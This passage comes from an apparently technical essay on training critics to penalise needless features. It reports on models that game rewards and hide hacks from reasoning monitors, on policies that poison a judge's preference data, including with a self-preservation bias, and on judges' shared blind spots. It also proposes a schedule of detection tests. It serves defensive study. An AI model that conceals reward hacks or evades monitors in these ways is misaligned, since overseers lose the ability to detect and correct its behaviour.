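Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse a similar choice using the economics of law enforcement. In the standard theory, a penalty deters a violation when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough. For AI agents, they find that rare audits are enough if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot predict which cases the auditor will check. If the agent can erase the evidence, deterring violations requires reducing the gain from them or making concealment harder. They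 also find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden.

In the lighthouse example, if the reward model adds 0.30 for a lighthouse and the critic catches 95% of them, a penalty above about 0.32 per catch removes the incentive to include one. If the policy finds wordings that lower the catch rate to 20%, the penalty has to exceed 1.50, and every false alarm then takes more than 1.50 off the reward for a sound answer. Removing the 0.30 from the reward removes the incentive whatever the catch rate. The theory concerns agents that weigh gains against risks, which a policy with a simple verbal habit may not do. But even without such weighing, reward training can still favour wordings that the critic misses.

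When edits or training records identify the cause of a flagged feature, a developer should remove that cause first, as OpenAI did when it dropped the scorer that favoured creatures. This is also safer when the critic is only moderately accurate, because people can check one repair more thoroughly than thousands of automatic penalties.

A penalty makes more sense when the cause is unknown or hard to fix, as with a model's tendency to agree with users. It can also be better when the developer wants to keep the cause. For example, a scorer that rewards playful writing may be useful even if it also encourages goblins, and a penalty on needless goblins would preserve the rest of the playfulness. If the flags suggest a hidden objective, however, the developer should investigate before penalising anything, because a penalty may teach the policy to hide the signs without changing the objective.

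Removing the cause doesn't necessarily remove a habit the policy has already learned. After the repair, the plain and flourished answers both score 0.9, so further training doesn't favour either. The developer can retrain from a version saved before the habit began, or add a temporary penalty. Subtracting half the suspicion, which was too weak before the repair, now gives 0.85 for the plain answer and 0.65 for the flourished one. The penalty no longer has to outweigh a bonus, so it can be small, and a small penalty does less damage when the critic is wrong. The developer can remove it once the rate of lighthouses falls to the human rate, then keep counting to see whether they return.

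## How critics are gamed and what limits it

When a critic's flags lower the reward, a policy can learn to avoid the flags while keeping its unnecessary features. It may hide what the critic penalises, influence the data the critic learns from, or benefit from blind spots it shares with the critic.

### Hiding what the critic penalises

A well-measured recent case involves a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Developers normally reward only the answer, so the model has little incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore catch misbehaviour that doesn't show in the answer. In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise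 a model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

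Suppose the model used 1,000 hacks in a sample from the start of the run, mentioning 888 of them and not the other 112. If hacks became 26% more common, as the features typical of them did, a sample of the same size from the end would contain 1,260 hacks, about 801 mentioned and 459 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, but a developer who counted only the suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement.

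In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward, the model used hack-related words about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although two runs are a weak basis for predicting how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Google's figures don't transfer directly to a critic for needless features, which usually reads only the answer. In Google's case, the model could stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning and still take it elsewhere. But if a model habitually adds a needless lighthouse to its answers, it can't hide the lighthouse from the critic while still showing it to the user.

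A model can game a critic by leaving out criticism of its own answer. In the closest example, from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), a model links two words through a chain of familiar phrases, then lists every reason why a link might be invalid. A language model grades the links after reading the whole response. Honest criticism draws the grader's attention to bad links, so models optimised for this reward learned to leave out this criticism. A coding policy could similarly keep its redundant error handling but stop mentioning it in the summary.

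More often, the policy will probably switch to anchors or surround the lighthouse with text that makes it look relevant. As in Google's run, fewer flags don't necessarily mean less of the underlying behaviour. A developer with access to the reasoning can have a critic review it, as long as the reasoning isn't used in the reward. Even then, the reasoning may leave things out. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what its reasoning shows, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

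### Shaping the data that the critic learns from

A critic that learns from comparisons between the policy's own answers depends on which answers the policy writes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed how far this can distort a judge. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that about half of its answers to prompts containing "can you" were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and didn't mention it.

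They then followed the usual steps of preference training. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learned to score the best answer above the worst. GPT-4.1 had no liking for the word "AI". Shown two answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the word in 79.4% of cases. But the better answers were usually the ones that contained it:

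| Pairs used to train the reward model | Ranked by GPT-4.1 | Ranked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer mentions "AI" | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected answer mentions "AI" | 0.12% | 1.31% |

The reward model learned from these pairs to reward the word "AI" itself. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one with "AI" in 76.9% of cases, while the judge it had learned from tended to prefer the one without. Training against the reward model raised the share of answers that mention "AI" from 19.4% to nearly 100%. These answers also won more comparisons with the original model's, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought training was going well.

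Hahm and colleagues got similar results with nine other biases, including promoting Nike, claiming that one gender is superior and seeking self-preservation. The "can you" trigger wasn't necessary. In a version without it, 45.4% of single answers mentioned "AI", and picking the answer the reward model scored highest raised the share to 65.0% with two answers and 97.2% with sixteen. If an answer with the word always beat one without it, the share with two answers would be 1 − 0.546², or 70%, so the reward model behaved almost as if the word decided the outcome.

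The effect depended on the link between the word and quality. Picking from sixteen answers raised the share with "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2% when those answers were only slightly better, but didn't raise it when they were no better. Training on the tampered data also raised the share in models that had no such link of their own, from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. In another test, mixing 5% of tampered pairs into ordinary preference data was enough to amplify the bias.

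The researchers built this policy on purpose and leave open whether ordinary training produces one. A milder link could easily arise by accident. For instance, people who enjoy playful answers may produce preference data that favours goblins.

The removal test protects a critic's training data from this problem because the two versions it compares differ in only one feature. For example, GPT-4.1 favoured answers without "AI" when the content was similar, but its rankings favoured answers with "AI" when the policy controlled which answers it saw.

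Even an unbiased critic may not stop the habit. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models, and all four preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. When these models picked the best of several answers from the tampering policy, the share with "AI" still rose, because the answers with "AI" were better in other ways.

Suppose a policy's answers with a lighthouse are also its most careful ones, and average 2.0 points against 1.2 for the rest. If a critic subtracts 0.3 for the lighthouse, they still score higher, at 1.7. A penalty above 0.8 would reverse the order, but training would then favour the careless answers, because the policy doesn't produce careful answers without a lighthouse. The developer could create some by deleting the lighthouse from careful answers, then fine-tune the policy on them before applying any penalty. Hahm and colleagues also conclude that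 developers need to separate bias from quality in the outputs, but they didn't test this remedy.

One tested way to detect this tampering is to look for clusters in a model's internal activations. If a policy writes two distinct kinds of answer to a prompt, its answers should form two clusters with different average rewards. Of 200 prompts, 50 showed clear clusters for the tampering policy, compared with two for an ordinary model. The most common word pair in the detected prompts was "can you", so the test also helped identify the trigger. But its false positive rate was 56%, so it can suggest prompts to investigate but can't reliably show that tampering occurred.

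### Blind spots that the critic shares with the policy

A critic can also miss a habit because the habit looks natural to it. This is most likely when the critic and the policy are the same model, as in DeepSeek's recent training. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied models that ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did.

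Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of this bias. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text, and a developer can't solve the problem by anonymizing the critic's inputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If that explanation is right, it is a problem for a critic meant to flag habits, because a habit is text to which the policy assigns high probability.

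Evidence about models from the same family is mixed:

- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families slightly more than other judges did, by 3.80% and 2.63%. The Qwen judge favoured its family less, by 2.78%.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found self-preference in all of them. In the Qwen family, nine of twelve pairings of different models also showed a preference.
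- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards their own families.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of three families after it allowed for human scores and for opinions that the other judges shared. The largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations.

Using a critic from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is uncertain. *Who Judges Matters* cites a finding that judges favour models that function similarly to them, so a critic from a different company isn't necessarily independent.

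These studies also miss the blind spots that should worry a developer most, the preferences that all the judges share, because they compare each judge with other judges. Suppose judges from three companies each score answers that include a lighthouse 0.4 points higher than people would. The measured self-preference is zero because the judges agree, but all three overrate those answers. Finding such shared preferences requires a comparison with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found several, including one for jargon.

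A second critic also helps less when it shares the first critic's blind spots. Suppose two critics each miss 30% of needless features. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same feature 9% of the time. Now suppose both critics miss the same 20% of needless features because those features look natural to them, perhaps due to similar training data, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but both miss the same feature about 21% of the time. A developer can measure the overlap by running both critics on features that people have already identified as needless.

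### Keeping a critic out of training

If the policy learns to evade one critic, another critic that has never affected the reward should still catch some of what the first one misses. A growing gap between their flag rates would be a warning. No published study has tested such a held-out critic for needless features, but two results support the idea. In Google's comparison run, the model's reasoning kept mentioning hacks because the reward was computed without access to it. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a weak judge, a separate panel rejected most of the rubric items that the judge newly credited by the end of training.

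In *Alignment Tampering*, outside reward models that took no part in building the tampered data still gave higher scores to answers with the unwanted word. A held-out judge that gives one overall score can therefore make the same mistake as the first judge. The held-out judge should instead flag specific features and, where possible, come from a different model with different training data.

A critic left out of the reward code is no longer held out if a developer uses it to choose between versions of a policy. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions, all with a true flag rate of 10%, and measures each on a sample that gives a random error of one percentage point. The lowest measured rate will be about 8.1%, by luck. Measuring the chosen version again on new outputs removes that error. But if some versions are better at getting past the critic, choosing the lowest rate selects for that ability,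 and the same critic won't reveal it even on new outputs. The developer should therefore use a different critic to certify the chosen version.

Separation can also fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of a Claude model's written reasoning to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning. A developer can reduce this risk by storing the held-out critic where the training program has no permission to call it, and by checking the logs for its scores.

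If every critic's flags are used only for human review, the policy gets no reward for avoiding them, so they should stay informative for longer. Some pressure remains, because reviewers who discard every version with many flags select for policies that avoid flags, though far more slowly than a reward would. Review also doesn't correct a habit until someone fixes its cause. A reasonable compromise is to use one critic to penalise the policy and keep another for review.

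### Updating the critic and finding its errors first

Updating a critic worked well against new exploits in the experiments with discriminators and with RLAC, but it has worked less well against tampered data. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of training. In each, they collected fresh comparisons from the best policy so far, added them to the old ones, trained a new reward model and started again from the initial policy. In the second and third rounds, the bias grew as fast as before. It grew more slowly in the fourth and hardly at all in the fifth, but quality also improved more slowly.

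The new comparisons helped only by diluting the older pairs that had trained the reward model to score mentions of "AI" higher. By then nearly every answer mentioned "AI", so both answers in most new pairs contained the word, and the reward model could learn nothing about it from them. A critic would have the same difficulty with a policy that puts a lighthouse in every answer. The developer has to add answers without a lighthouse, either by editing existing ones or by taking them from a reference model.

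More robust kinds of reward model had a similar trade-off. Two, InfoRM and RRM, limited the share of answers with "AI" to 59% and 67%, but the trained policies beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. A third, WARM, let the share reach 100%, and its policy won more than 90% of comparisons.

Developers can also look for a judge's errors before any policy exploits them. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model to guide this search. It starts with a policy that writes good answers. At each step the policy proposes several likely next words, and a program chooses among them to lower the reward while keeping the text fluent. This produces good answers that the reward model underrates. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers add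 these answers to the training data with the right labels and retrain the reward model.

REFORM needed few extra pairs. For one dataset, it added about 4,250 to the original 42,537, whereas RRM used 340,296 in total. The corrected reward models generally lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when the researchers padded, repeated or misspelled parts of the test answers, but not when they changed the capitalisation. On unaltered answers, the corrected models scored 62.69% on one dataset and 67.01% on the other, compared with 63.28% and 68.75% for the ordinary models. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the differences amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

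Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim to find every error, and their method produces examples without explaining them. It also relies on the first policy's answers staying good while the program lowers their scores. They checked this with language models, which mostly agreed, but a critic of needless features would need a stricter check. A developer could search for sound answers that the critic wrongly flags and padded answers that it passes, then have people run the removal test on both before using them as training data. This search doesn't require training an adversary by reinforcement learning, as the game between the Hacker and the Auditor does.

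### Scoring with a frozen model's activations

A judge that reads a policy's internal activations has an extra weakness, because training can change those activations without changing the behaviour. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The policy can't alter the frozen copy, so it can affect the score only by changing its text.

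The researchers wanted to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small Google model. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled claims as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that detect a concept from a model's activations, to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, the model being trained could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction. The reward multiplied that score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so strange text that happened to score well with the probes would earn little.

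The number of false claims fell by 58% compared with the original model. Most of the reduction, 35 percentage points, came from inserting corrections while the policy was still writing its answer, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The corrections themselves accounted for another 13 points. Only 10 points came from the policy making fewer false claims unaided, which is the relevant figure for a developer who wants training to remove a habit.

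The researchers looked for two common forms of gaming and found neither. The trained policy could have avoided false claims by making fewer claims, but it averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model. It could also have made its answers worse in some other way, but in a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred its answer 50.9% of the time, which is within sampling error of an even split.

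Corrections that the probes chose from 256 candidates succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. So a model's activations may reveal a fault that the same model misses when asked to judge. Scoring with the probes was also about 90 times cheaper than with Gemini, at roughly $3,818 instead of $344,064 for the first 300 training steps.

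The policy trained for only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues think more optimisation could plausibly teach it to evade the probes. Gemini provided both the training labels and most of the final evaluation, so a false claim that Gemini accepts would count as a success in both, although the researchers also audited results by hand. On the trained policy, the probes caught only 56% of the false claims, though 85% of their flags were correct.

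A similar probe for needless features is untested. It would work only if a model's activations differ between sentences that are necessary for the task and sentences that aren't, and nobody has shown that they do. Prasad and colleagues name verbosity in code and reasoning as a target for future work.

### Rehearsing the training with a prompt

Biddulph and Carroll suggest a way to see what a reward encourages before training a policy on it. A second language model repeatedly rewrites the system prompt to earn a higher reward, while the first model's weights stay fixed. Any strategy that exploits the reward therefore tends to appear in the prompt in plain language.

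They tried this on the word puzzle and two other tasks with faulty rewards. In one, half the quiz questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following the hint. In the other, users asked about delusional beliefs, and the model was rewarded for agreeing with users who trusted AI but not with sceptical ones. When optimised prompts led to frequent hacking, a monitor that read the prompt usually found the strategy. It found the strategy less consistently in the written reasoning of models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Deleting the hacking instructions from the prompts lowered the faulty reward but reduced hacking and improved performance on the real goal.

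To test a second critic, the developer would run this search on the full reward, including the penalty for flags. If the optimised prompt instructs the model to disguise an image rather than omit it, the developer has found a weakness in the critic before the policy could learn to exploit it. The search takes fairly few calls to the model being optimised, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many.

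A clean prompt is much weaker evidence. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so the search can miss strategies that training would find. The models that rewrote the prompts seemed to avoid proposing hacks until the researchers asked for them. Some prompts caused hacking without describing it. And if the model already shows a habit as often as the reward favours, mentioning it in the prompt wouldn't raise the reward, so the prompt would probably leave out many tics learned in earlier training.

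### A test schedule

The tests below combine these methods. The schedule is a proposal, and developers should adjust the intervals and sample sizes to the length of the run.

| When | Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Search for the critic's errors and optimise a prompt against the full reward | Weaknesses that the policy might learn |
| Before training | Run every later test once on the starting policy | The values to compare with |
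| Every 100 steps | Record the flag rate, answer length and number of claims per answer | Sudden changes, including a policy that simply writes less |
| Every 500 steps | Run the held-out critic on 1,000 new answers | A gap between the two critics |
| Every 500 steps | Insert known needless features into the policy's current answers | Features that the training critic no longer catches in the new style |
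| Every 500 steps | Have people compare 400 answers with the starting policy's, without knowing which is which | A loss of quality |
| After training | Have people look for needless features in 1,000 answers, without seeing any flags | Habits that both critics miss |

With 400 pairs, the human comparison has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so it can detect a large loss of quality but not a small one. Testing for needless features requires prompts that often produce them. If only 0.5% of answers contain one, a sample of 1,000 answers will include about five, too few to tell whether the rate has halved.

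The clearest sign of gaming is a fall in the training critic's flags without a matching improvement in what people find. Other combinations suggest different problems:

| Training critic's flags | Held-out critic's flags | Needless features that people find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Fall | The habit is becoming rarer |
| Fall | No change | No change | The policy has learned to get past the training critic |
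| Fall | Fall | No change | The critics share a blind spot, or the held-out critic has influenced training |
| No change | No change | Rise | A new habit has appeared that neither critic detects |
| Fall | Fall | Fall, but answers lack things that users need | The policy is avoiding flags by leaving content out |

Suppose that before training, people find a needless image in 170 of 1,000 finance answers, and the training critic flags 160. Later the critic flags only 20, but people still find 165. The drop in flags is about 11 standard errors, which is too large to be chance, but the drop from 170 to 165 could easily be. When the developer reads the unflagged answers, most of the images are anchors.

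The developer should then stop applying the penalty, since further training will only reward anchors more. If anchors are added to the critic's training data, the policy may switch to spare tyres, so if the reward model favours vivid images in general, it is better to correct that preference first. Training can then resume from a version of the policy saved before the flags and the human findings diverged. If the developer used the held-out critic's flags to choose that version or to train the new critic, they must replace the held-out critic with a different one.
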